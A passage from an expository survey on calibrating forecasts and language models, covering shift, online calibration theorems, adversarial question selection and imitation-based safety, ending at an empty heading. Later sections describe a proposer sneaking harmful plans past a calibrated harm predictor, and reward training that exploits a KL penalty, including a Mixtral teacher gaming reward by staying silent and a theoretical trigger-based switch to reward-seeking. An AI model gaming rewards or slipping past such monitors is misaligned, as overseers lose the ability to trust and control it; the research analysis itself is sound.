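Grouping by both topic and features of the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim, lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets compared with grouping by topic alone. Correcting with the reasoning groups alone also improved calibration across topics.

Reweighting needs a sample of inputs from each new population to fit the weights, whereas multicalibration needs only old labelled cases, but the developer has to choose a class that contains the future shift. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) prove that a single predictor of this kind can estimate the average outcome in any new population almost as accurately as reweighting designed for that population. Their proof requires only multiaccuracy, a weaker property that doesn't separate cases by stated probability. *Multicalibration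 Boosting* (2026) extends the theory and cites experiments in which multicalibrated predictors did as well as reweighting and often better.

### Measurements across languages and subjects

Ovadia and others reported in 2019 that neural networks' uncertainty estimates get worse under distribution shift. For current language models, the most detailed measurements across languages come from *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each of several options. Other software acts on these probabilities directly, for example by blocking a request when the probability that it is harmful is high enough.

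The researchers compared each of 13 languages with English on the same questions. For each model, they also chose a confidence threshold above which its English answers were 95% accurate, then applied the same threshold to the other languages. The table gives averages over the 25 models, with changes in percentage points.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy above the English threshold |
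|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy, so the threshold let through twice as many errors in Tamil as in English. The true gap may be larger, because language models translated about a fifth of the non-English questions, and models did better on language-model translations than on human translations of the same questions.

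With 500 labelled examples per language, fitting a separate temperature reduced the average calibration error from 4.1 to 2.9 points. A new threshold based on the same number of examples restored accuracy to 94.9%. But confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well outside English, and remapping the confidence scores can't fix that if it keeps the answers in the same order. Maintaining 95% accuracy required accepting only 60% of answers in Tamil, compared with 85% in English.

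Translating a question changes its language but not the knowledge needed to answer it. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Marathi, an Indian language, to separate these two factors. The models' stated confidence was about as well calibrated on Marathi translations as on the original English questions, but substantially less so on 201 questions that native speakers had written from local Marathi news. So for these two models, unfamiliar facts seem to have mattered more than the language.

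Calibration also varies by subject, even within English. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence after answering, its calibration error was 0.08 on trivia, 0.11 on maths and 0.47 on logic puzzles. GPT-5.4's errors on the same subjects were 0.19, 0.32 and 0.29. Claude's calibration on trivia would have been a poor guide to its calibration on logic puzzles.

Corrections fitted on one set of questions can improve or worsen calibration on others. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state confidence on maths problems, which also improved their calibration on trivia and hard science questions, though noticeable errors remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared two versions of a method that uses agreement between answers. The version using token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data, but it did worse than the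 uncorrected token probabilities when transferred between maths data sets. The other version transferred better.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tried to transfer a confidence threshold from one set of factual questions, NQ Open, to another, TriviaQA. The method answers only when it can certify a low enough error rate, and it certified no answers on TriviaQA, even with reweighting. The paper attributes this to differences between the question sets, but the method also certified no answers when it used only labelled TriviaQA examples, so distribution shift can't be the whole explanation.

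### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by teaching a model to recognise what it knows, a skill that should apply to any subject. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* by training ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them.

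The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a set of generated arithmetic problems. The researchers kept whole categories out of training, such as philosophy, ophthalmology and easy multiplication, and tested the models on those. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. Its consistency was

1 − (entropy of its answer probabilities) / ln(number of options)

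which is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. Accuracy and consistency can differ sharply. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has an accuracy of 1% but a consistency of 88%.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test questions (r = 0.04). The researchers then added a linear probe and a small set of trainable weights to each model, and trained them with squared error to predict the original model's accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.73. Part of this rise may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of using the confidence the model stated in words.

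The trained confidence tracked accuracy more closely on held-out arithmetic problems and consistency more closely on held-out medical topics. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency in arithmetic, compared with 0.81 and 0.94 in medicine. The model was often highly confident on medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. The ten models together showed the same pattern.

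The likely reason is distance from the training data. Easy multiplication closely resembles the arithmetic in the training set, while ophthalmology is a new topic. On academic and medical questions, the arithmetic-trained models' confidence tracked consistency instead of accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as questions became less similar to their nearest training examples (r = 0.49).

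During training, the models also learned to track consistency first and only later learned their accuracy on particular training questions. On the academic and medical sets, this later learning didn't extend to new topics. A probe placed halfway through the network tracked consistency as well as one at the end, but lost most of the ability to track accuracy. The consistency signal therefore doesn't come only from the answer probabilities that the network is about to output.

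Calibration helps explain why consistency is a reasonable fallback. If a model's answer probabilities q are calibrated, option i is correct with probability q(i), so the model is right with probability q(i) when it answers i. Its expected accuracy is therefore Σ q(i)², which depends only on how concentrated its answers are. With four options, this sum can't be below 25%. The trained Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25% on the medical questions, although its accuracy on many of them was close to zero. Where the model is confidently wrong, its answer probabilities aren't calibrated, and their concentration doesn't show that its accuracy is low.

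Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can be as confident in false claims as in true ones, so errors it makes consistently may be impossible to detect from the model alone. Their evidence comes from small, compressed models that answer multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, and it may not extend to larger models or longer answers. Correlation also does not imply calibration, since a forecaster who always states half the true probability gives forecasts that are perfectly correlated with it but too low.

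## Recalibrating as outcomes arrive

Reweighting and multicalibration correct for shifts that a developer can describe or sample in advance. A forecaster who learns each outcome before making her next forecast doesn't need that description or sample. She can guarantee a low calibration error on any sequence of yes-or-no events, even if an adversary who knows her method chooses the outcomes. To get this guarantee, she must pick some of her forecasts at random.

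### Why predictable forecasts fail

Suppose a forecaster uses a fixed rule to turn everything she has seen so far into a probability of rain. An adversary who knows the rule can work out each forecast in advance and make it rain exactly when the forecast is 50% or less. It then rains every time she forecasts 20% and never when she forecasts 80%. Every probability she states is off by at least 50 percentage points, however well she learns from past errors. Oakes and Dawid both published arguments of this kind in 1985.

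A language model is predictable in this sense because its weights and the context fully determine its probabilities, even though software samples its tokens at random. A Bayesian mixture that updates after every symbol is also predictable, so low regret doesn't protect it from this adversary.

### The Foster–Vohra theorem

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that randomising solves the problem. On a given day the forecaster might say 70% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The adversary knows these odds and the whole history, but must choose the weather without seeing which number she draws. Under these rules, some forecasting method has an expected calibration error that goes to zero against every adversary. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

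Hart's proof starts with an easier game, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy and therefore the true chance of rain each day. She rounds this chance to the nearest of N evenly spaced values, so each forecast is off by at most 1/(2N). Luck also makes the frequency of rain differ from its probability, which over T days adds at most ½√(N/T) to her expected calibration error. If T is N³, her total expected calibration error is at most 1/N.

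The minimax theorem of game theory then lets the forecaster do without knowing the adversary's strategy. In a game with finitely many moves where players may randomise, the theorem implies that if she has a good enough reply to each of the adversary's strategies, she also has a single strategy that is good enough against all of them. She can therefore bring her expected error down to 10 percentage points within 1,000 rounds, and to 1 point within a million. The proof shows that such a strategy exists but doesn't specify it.

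### One algorithm, step by step

Foster published an explicit algorithm in 1999. It is an example of what Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, call forecast hedging, which means choosing forecasts so that new errors tend to cancel old ones. In one version, the forecaster divides the range from 0 to 100% into N equal bins and only ever states their midpoints. With ten bins, these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Each day she does the following:

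1. For each midpoint, she takes the days on which she stated it and counts the rainy ones. The *excess* is this count minus the number there would have been at the bin's upper edge. The *shortfall* is the number there would have been at the lower edge, minus the count.
2. If some midpoint has no positive excess or shortfall, she states it.
3. Otherwise, she finds two neighbouring midpoints, the lower with an excess and the higher with a shortfall.
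4. She picks one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the excess and the shortfall.

Such a pair always exists at step 3. The lowest bin can't have a shortfall, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% of days, and the highest bin can't have an excess. So somewhere in the sequence, a bin with an excess must come directly before one with a shortfall.

Suppose a forecaster has given a 65% chance of rain on 100 days, of which 75 were rainy, and a 75% chance on 50 days, of which 25 were rainy. The edge between the two bins is 70%, which would correspond to 70 rainy days in the first group and 35 in the second. The first group therefore has an excess of 5 rainy days, and the second has a shortfall of 10. She now says 65% with probability 2/3 and 75% with probability 1/3. If it rains, the excess grows by 0.3 if she said 65%, or the shortfall shrinks by 0.3 if she said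 75%. If it stays dry, the excess shrinks by 0.7 if she said 65%, or the shortfall grows by 0.7 if she said 75%.

To see why this works, add up the squares of all positive excesses and shortfalls. When an excess A changes by δ, its square changes by 2Aδ + δ². The odds in step 4 make the 2Aδ terms cancel on average, whatever the weather, and δ² is at most 1. After T rounds the expected sum of squares is therefore at most T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the excesses and shortfalls themselves then add up to at most √(NT) on average. Dividing by T and adding half the width of a bin gives

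expected calibration error ≤ 1/(2N) + √(N/T)

With ten bins and 100,000 rounds, this is 6 percentage points. The best N is roughly T^(1/3), which makes the error shrink in proportion to T^(−1/3).

### How fast the error can fall

Theorists usually state the total error over T rounds, which is T times the average. In these terms, the classical guarantee is T^(2/3), up to a constant factor. Nobody improved on it for more than two decades, until Dagan and others lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount in 2025. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit figure, T^0.66294, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. If the constant factors were equal, this would reduce the error over a million rounds by about 5%.

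Dai and Fishelson's proof uses the minimax theorem and gives no efficient algorithm. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, gives an algorithm that beats T^(2/3), again by an unspecified amount. The algorithm is efficient only in theory, because its running time grows roughly as T^3.5, or about 10²¹ steps for a million rounds. Dagan and others showed that no forecaster can guarantee a total calibration error below about T^0.54389. The best possible exponent is still unknown.

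*On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) proved that a forecaster can keep total smooth calibration error, which treats nearby forecasts almost alike, to about √T over T forecasts. The total can be lower even when the outcomes are fair coin flips. A forecaster who knows the coin is fair can shade her forecasts slightly away from 50% to offset past errors, and her total then grows only as a power of log T.

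Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, found a stronger adversary in November 2026, with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. This adversary tracks a balance, which is the number of rainy days minus the sum of the forecasts. When the balance is positive, the adversary makes rain more likely than 50%, so the forecaster has to forecast an even higher chance to bring the balance down. Her overestimates then occur at high forecasts and her underestimates at low ones, a pattern that counts toward smooth calibration error. If the balance reaches √T/3, the adversary makes it rain every day from then on, so the balance can't shrink. It does the reverse when the balance is negative. Against this adversary, every forecaster has an expected total smooth calibration error of at least 0.058√T.

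Distance from calibration is the total amount by which the forecasts would have to change to become perfectly calibrated, and it also grows as √T. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (2024) gives a simple algorithm that keeps this distance to at most 2√T+1 on every sequence. Over a million rounds, that bound equals an average change of about 0.2 percentage points per forecast.

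That algorithm is deterministic, so an adversary who predicts its forecasts can still make its ordinary calibration error large. Suppose a forecaster alternates between 50% and 50.1%, and the adversary makes it rain only on the 50% days. Her ordinary calibration error is about 50 points, yet lowering every 50.1% to 50% would make her perfectly calibrated. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% would still be wrong every day. Foster and Hart answer that near such a threshold the two choices are about equally good in expectation, so people can switch between them gradually. Tolerating this kind of error lets the forecaster publish her forecast before the adversary chooses the outcome.

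### Squared error and log-loss

Swap regret is the amount by which the best remapping of a forecaster's stated probabilities, chosen in hindsight, would have lowered her total loss. For a proper loss, this is the calibration part of that loss. If she stated p on n(p) occasions and the event occurred in a fraction f(p) of them, her swap regret is

squared error: Σ n(p) (p − f(p))²

log-loss: Σ n(p) KL(f(p) ‖ p)

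Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025), in *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration*, call the log-loss version KL-calibration. The forecaster who said 80% ten times and was right six times has a total calibration error of 0.4 under squared error and 1.05 nats under log-loss.

Luo and colleagues prove that some forecaster can keep the expected KL-calibration error to at most a constant times T^(1/3) (ln T)^(5/3) against any sequence of outcomes. The exponent is lower than for ordinary calibration error mainly because squaring small gaps makes them much smaller. If forecasts are off by T^(−1/3) on average, the gaps add up to T^(2/3), but their squares can add up to as little as T^(1/3). At a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 80, so the bound is about 8,000 nats, or 0.008 nats per forecast, times the unknown constant.

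This bound also comes from the minimax theorem. The same researchers give an explicit algorithm for a weaker version, which judges the forecaster by the probabilities she assigns to the possible forecasts rather than by the forecasts she draws. In both cases, the allowed forecasts must lie closer together near 0 and 1, where log-loss is most sensitive to small errors. Forecasting 0.1% when the frequency is 1% adds an average of 0.014 nats to the log-loss per forecast, nearly 90 times as much as forecasting 50% when the frequency is 50.9%.

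A low KL-calibration error also implies low swap regret for squared error and many other proper losses. People who weigh errors differently can therefore use the same forecasts, and none of them could have gained much by systematically reinterpreting the probabilities.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can meet these guarantees without knowing anything about the weather. In *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, Gupta and Ramdas (2023) ran Foster's 1999 algorithm on historical rain data. In the long run, its forecasts were calibrated but of little use, because it predicted only the average frequency of rain.

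Calibration measures can penalise a forecaster for reporting the true probabilities. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence that repeats three events: a fair coin flip, an event that never happens and one that always happens. An honest forecaster predicts 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 1,000 repetitions, the number of heads typically differs from 500 by about 13, so she has a small calibration error.

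A dishonest forecaster can get a perfect calibration score. Like the honest forecaster, she says 50% for the coin. If it lands heads, she then says 50% for the event she knows won't happen, and if it lands tails, she says 50% for the event she knows will happen, so exactly half of her 50% forecasts come true. Her Brier score is twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, because in every block she hides what she knows about one event.

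Proper losses reward honest forecasts, but they don't measure calibration alone, since even perfect forecasts of fair coin flips have a Brier score of 0.25. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a measure that picks a random subset of the rounds, computes the smooth calibration error on it and averages over all subsets. The forecaster can't tell which past errors will count, so she gains little by offsetting them. Honest forecasts have an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and a forecaster can still keep the total error over T rounds to about √T when an adversary chooses the outcomes.

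In August 2026, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no sequential measure can reward honesty perfectly if it also reliably separates calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones. The obstacle is that extreme bad luck can make an honest forecaster look miscalibrated. Suppose she says 50% for a long run of fair coins and every one lands tails. If she knows that the next events are certain to happen, she can look calibrated by saying 50% for those too, instead of 100%.

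Such histories are so rare that a measure can remove almost all of a forecaster's incentive to lie. Gokul and colleagues subtract an allowance for sampling error from the smooth calibration error, set any negative result to zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The most a forecaster can gain by lying then shrinks almost exponentially with the number of rounds. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that a measure can remove the incentive entirely when all the forecasts come before any outcomes.

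### Calibeating

A better aim is to correct a skilled forecaster's probabilities without losing what she knows. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) does this by replacing each forecast with how often the event happened the previous times she gave that forecast. Suppose it rains every other day, and she gives a 75% chance of rain before each rainy day and 25% before each dry one. After one day of each kind, the corrected forecasts are always right: 100% before rainy days and 0% before dry ones.

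Calibeating is named for its guarantee that, on every sequence, the corrected forecasts beat the original Brier score by the original's calibration error, up to a term that shrinks in proportion to (log T)/T, where T is the number of forecasts. *Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method amounts to running a separate low-regret predictor for each value the original forecaster states, and that it extends to other proper losses.

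Under log-loss, the task for each of these predictors is the coin-flipping problem from the section on sequential prediction. If the forecaster uses ten values 10,000 times each, normalised maximum likelihood has a regret of about 4.8 nats per value, which is 48 nats in total or 0.0005 nats per forecast. The predictors can't use the raw frequencies, because predicting 0 or 1 risks an infinite loss.

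The excess loss grows with the number of distinct forecasts, and a language model rarely outputs the same probability twice. A developer therefore has to group the model's probabilities into bins, which discards any information that distinguishes cases within a bin. The corrected forecasts are also predictable, so an adversary can still make them miscalibrated. For yes-or-no events, Chen and colleagues combine the correction with a randomised method, which keeps the excess loss from calibeating proportional to log T and limits the total squared calibration error to about √T.

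### Online Platt scaling

Platt scaling is the two-parameter remapping σ(a × logit(p) + b) that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to their 45 public models. Gupta and Ramdas update a and b after every outcome instead of fitting them once. For any sequence of outcomes, if the original probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, the total log-loss is close to that of the best fixed a and b. For 100,000 forecasts and √(a² + b²) ≤ 2, their bound on the difference is about 540 nats, or 0.005 per forecast.

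The best fixed pair may itself be miscalibrated, so they add one of two corrections. Tracking is calibeating with ten bins. Hedging runs Foster's algorithm separately in each bin, and only this version has a calibration guarantee against an adversary. The guarantee is loose, allowing an expected error of 11 percentage points after 100,000 rounds with ten bins.

They tested the methods on four public data sets, using random forests (large collections of decision trees) as the original forecasters. To create a shift, they ordered the cases. For example, they sorted bank customers roughly by age and trained the forecaster on the first 1,000. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than the uncorrected forecasts, a fixed remapping or one refitted at intervals. Adding tracking gave the lowest error, usually by a clear margin, and also did best when they shuffled the data to remove the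 shift. Sharpness, which measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes, fell by only about 0.005.

In a simulation with a more extreme shift, the original forecaster ended up predicting the opposite of what happened. Online Platt scaling learned to reverse those forecasts, while a remapping fitted before the shift would have left them wrong.

These experiments did not involve language models, but Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried a related idea on four such models in *REHEARSE*. Each model stated its confidence in its answers to a series of practice questions and received a score based on a proper loss. The prompt for new questions then included a summary of the model's past over- or underconfidence. Averaged over three benchmarks, this reduced expected calibration error by 58% without retraining. Unlike the randomised algorithms, this method has no guarantee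 if the questions change.

### What a language model deployment must supply

The guarantees require the developer to learn whether each event occurred. The outcome can arrive after the next forecast, since *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) gives algorithms that learn from late outcomes. But an outcome that takes a year to arrive can't correct the forecasts made during that year. If staff check only the answers that look doubtful, the guarantee covers only those answers. Checking a random tenth of all answers avoids this bias, but collecting the same number of outcomes takes ten times as long as it would if staff checked every answer.

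Each forecast also needs a definite event, such as "the program passes these tests", and a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether it happened. Two outcomes are best, because with K outcomes the total squared calibration error in Chen and colleagues' bound grows as T^((K−1)/(K+1)) over T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an average squared error of 0.01 per round takes 1,000 rounds for two outcomes, 100,000 for four and 100 billion for ten. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) proves that when there are many outcomes, the number of rounds must grow exponentially with a power of the precision required. A developer therefore can't calibrate a whole next-token distribution this way, but can calibrate the probability that the top token is correct.

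Finally, the guarantee requires enough rounds. Hart's figure of 1,000 rounds for an error of 10 points applies to all forecasts together. A developer who runs a separate copy of the method for each of 50 kinds of question would need 1,000 outcomes of each kind, or 50,000 in total, to get the same guarantee for each.

| Use | Event | When the outcome is known | Does it meet the needs? |
|---|---|---|---|
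| Writing code | The program passes its tests | Within minutes | Yes |
| Sorting customer messages | A reviewer agrees with the label | Within days | Yes, if reviewers check a random sample |
| Forecasting elections and wars | The stated event happens | After months or years | Only with many forecasts pooled together |
| Answering the public's factual questions | The answer is correct | Usually never | No |
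| Giving open-ended advice | None defined | Never | No |

Pooling unrelated forecasts increases the sample size but weakens the result, because a system that is calibrated on wars and elections together may not be calibrated on either.

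## Questions chosen to expose errors

Recalibrating a model against an adversary requires knowing the outcomes, which a chatbot's developer rarely learns. Without them, the model's guarantees hold only on average. A good average limits how many questions the model can answer badly, but an adversary can choose to ask only those questions.

Excess log-loss is never negative, so Markov's inequality implies that the share of questions where it reaches a given value is at most its mean divided by that value. A mean excess of 0.01 nats therefore allows up to 1% of questions to have an excess of one nat or more, and up to 0.1% to have ten nats or more. If a question has one certain answer, an excess of one nat means that the model gives that answer a probability of about 37%, and ten nats means about 1 in 22,000.

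Someone searching for errors needs only the questions that the model answers badly. If these make up 1% of questions and she can recognise a bad answer, she finds one after 100 random attempts on average, and 500 attempts succeed more than 99% of the time. She can then repeat that question as often as she likes. If the model's average excess log loss were a tenth as large, the only effect might be that she needs 1,000 attempts on average instead of 100.

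### Selection by a better-informed proposer

Even a perfectly calibrated predictor can do badly when someone chooses the questions to expose its errors. Suppose a predictor estimates the chance that a proposed plan would cause harm. It gives 10,000 plans a 1% chance each, and 100 of them are harmful, so it is calibrated. If a proposer can recognise the harmful plans and submits only those, the predictor still gives each one a 1% chance of harm. A rule that approves any plan below 5% then approves every one, and the predictor's average log-loss rises from 0.056 to 4.6 nats.

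The proposer exploits the grouping term, which is the loss from giving the same forecast to cases that differ. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) explains that people can act on calibrated probabilities as if they were the best possible ones. This holds for plans drawn at random from the 10,000, but fails when someone who knows more than the predictor chooses the plans.

Her knowledge of which plans are harmful can be quite poor. If she flags 90% of the harmful plans and 5% of the harmless ones, she submits 585 plans, of which 15% are harmful. She also doesn't need to intend harm. A program that searches for the most profitable plans has the same effect if harmful plans tend to be more profitable.

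Choosing cases by their stated probability alone doesn't break calibration, because calibration holds separately at each stated probability. Choosing them using information that the forecast doesn't reflect can break it. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) uses such information to improve calibration. In its simplest example, one feature of each case shows whether the predictor is calibrated on that case, and a system that answers only the calibrated cases has no calibration error. A hostile questioner who knew the feature would ask about the cases where the predictor is miscalibrated.

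### Passing every test in a class

One defence is to require forecasts that withstand every test a questioner of limited ability could run. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, compare real outcomes with simulated ones, which they draw at random using the predictor's own probabilities. A test reads a case and its outcome, then outputs 0 or 1. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test A in a stated class,

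|Pr(A outputs 1 on real outcomes) − Pr(A outputs 1 on simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε

The proposer's knowledge can serve as a test that outputs 1 when she recognises a plan as harmful and the outcome is harm. The test outputs 1 on 1% of plans with real outcomes, but on only 0.01% when outcomes are simulated from a predictor that gives every plan a 1% chance of harm. The difference is 0.0099, so that predictor fails the test at ε = 0.001.

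The tolerance ε has to be small compared with the share s of cases the questioner selects, because the average forecast on those cases can be wrong by up to ε/s. If she selects 1% of cases, a tolerance of 0.01 guarantees nothing, while 0.0001 limits the average error to one percentage point.

The amount of computation the guarantee requires depends on what information the tests have access to. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive five years. In the table, S is the size of the tests, d is the length of a patient's description, and c is a constant.

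| What the board can see | Size of predictor that is enough |
|---|---|
| Patients and outcomes | c × S/ε² |
| Also the forecasts for those patients | c × S/ε² |
| Also forecasts for any q patients it asks about | S × q^(c/ε²) |
| Also the program's code | d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

The first two rows correspond closely to multiaccuracy and multicalibration. Dwork and colleagues build the predictor as the multicalibration algorithm does, by repeated corrections, each based on a test that the current forecasts fail. This takes roughly 1/ε² rounds, and each round adds one test to the program. But if a test can query the predictor q times, each new version has to contain about q copies of the last one. With ε = 0.1 and q = 10, a hundred rounds would multiply the program's size by 10¹⁰⁰. Under a plausible assumption about how hard it is to count certain patterns in networks, no construction can avoid this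 kind of growth in general.

None of these sizes depends on how complicated the truth is, because the predictor only has to pass the tests. Suppose an event is certain in half of all cases and impossible in the rest, and no efficient program can tell which is which. A predictor that always says 50% passes every efficient test, although it is off by 50 points in every case. A questioner who can tell the cases apart can ask only about those where the event is certain, and the predictor will still say 50% each time.

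A questioner can expose a predictor's errors without having a faster computer. Suppose she multiplies two huge secret primes and asks whether the smaller one ends in 3 or 7. She knows the answer, but a predictor that sees only the product and can't factor it can do no better than assign "yes" a probability of 50%. She can then ask only about products for which the answer is yes.

Some safety arguments based on honest prediction also do not cover hostile questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes adversarial queries and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads).

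### Imitators that ask for help

Another defence is to let the model hand over decisions when it is unsure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a program that imitates a demonstrator and can ask her to choose any action herself. It gives weights to possible models of her behaviour and updates them as the Bayesian mixture does, but it doesn't average their predictions. At each step it does the following:

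1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
3. It acts with those probabilities, and with the remaining probability θ it asks the demonstrator.

Suppose the program keeps two models. One gives action A 70% and action B 30%, and the other gives each 50%. The program chooses A with probability 50% and B with probability 30%, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. If any model it keeps gives an action probability 0, the program never takes that action on its own.

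As long as the true model is among those kept, the program's own probability for an action is never higher than the demonstrator's. When the program asks her to choose, she does so with her usual probabilities. The total probability of any action is therefore at most 1 + θ times what it would be if she always chose, where θ is the probability that the program asks. In a single step, an action she rarely takes can become at most twice as likely, and the maximum increase is smaller when the program seldom asks.

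Let w be the initial weight of the true model. The paper proves that this model is always among those kept with probability at least 1 − α/w. It also proves that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

M = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

so requests for help become rare. Finally, take a bad event that would have probability P over t steps if the demonstrator always acted. The probability that it happens under the imitator, with the true model always kept, is at most

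t²M / [ln(t²M / 27P)]³

apart from a small correction to the logarithm. This goes to zero as P does, but very slowly. With two actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the true model stays in the set with at least 99% probability, but M is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is below 100% only if P is less than about 10 to the power of −158 million. The doubling argument is stronger here, since it limits the increase to a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, though that is still enormous. Both results are most useful for events that the demonstrator would never cause. If P is 0, the imitator can't cause them either while the true model is in the set.

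The program may need much less help than the worst case suggests. In a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, it imitated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and it considered about half a million possible models of her choices. In each of 20 runs, about 12,000 of the 32,768 steps called for a recommendation. The program asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

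These theorems allow almost any environment, including a hostile questioner, provided that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts differently depending on who chose an action. However, they assume realizability, which is often infeasible according to the paper. Choosing α requires an estimate of w, and the paper gives no general method for estimating it. The demonstrator must also remain available. The theorems compare the imitator with what the demonstrator would do in the same situation, so a question that would trick her may trick the imitator too.

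### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

Chatbot developers more often rely on the KL penalty described earlier, which discourages reward training from moving a model too far from its starting point. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail to prevent a behaviour even if the starting model is an ideal Bayesian imitator of people who avoid it.

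Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the imitator has too little evidence to rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.5%. The KL divergence that measures the imitator's excess log-loss on her behaviour is only 0.005 nats. A trained model that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the model sometimes does something she never does. Reward training could even make the action certain, which would raise the model's divergence from the imitator to ln(1/0.005), or 5.3 nats.

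The main theorem concerns an imitator that uses Solomonoff's prior, which favours short programs. For every program that models the person, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until an unprecedented event occurs, then predicts that she will pursue a high reward. If the second program needs Δ extra bits of code, its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's. Both programs predicted the past data equally well, so learning hasn't changed this ratio.

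The imitator therefore still gives reward-seeking behaviour at least that share of its weight after the event. A model that switches to this behaviour has a total divergence of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however long the behaviour continues. Δ is small if the event, the reward and the target level of reward are simple to describe.

More data about the person doesn't improve this bound. It only uses up simple events that could have served as the trigger, and it does so very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

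They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly released language model. Mixtral played a student, and a model trained from it by reinforcement learning played a teacher. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. They limited the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. The student then stayed silent too, which the scoring program rated as neutral and gave half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, because once a conversation contains several silences, Mixtral itself predicts more of them. The divergence per token can therefore be small even when behaviour changes completely. Making conversations longer without raising the limit didn't make silence less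 frequent.

GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the teacher trained with a 20-nat budget 89% of the time, and better than the one trained with a 10-nat budget 85% of the time. A 10-nat budget can raise an event's probability from 1 in 22,000 to 1. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the trained model is probably further from real people than from Mixtral.

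This evidence supports only part of the theory. There were just seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because it had learned too little. Silence was a simple way to get a high reward, but the theory would attribute that simplicity to its being the best way, which was not the reason here. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the resulting behaviour was bad but not catastrophic.

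The proposed remedy is to measure divergence from the cautious imitator instead. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, so any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. The model would sometimes have to ask for help, because the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1. Nobody knows how to approximate this imitator at the scale of a language model, so the remedy remains untested.

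### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

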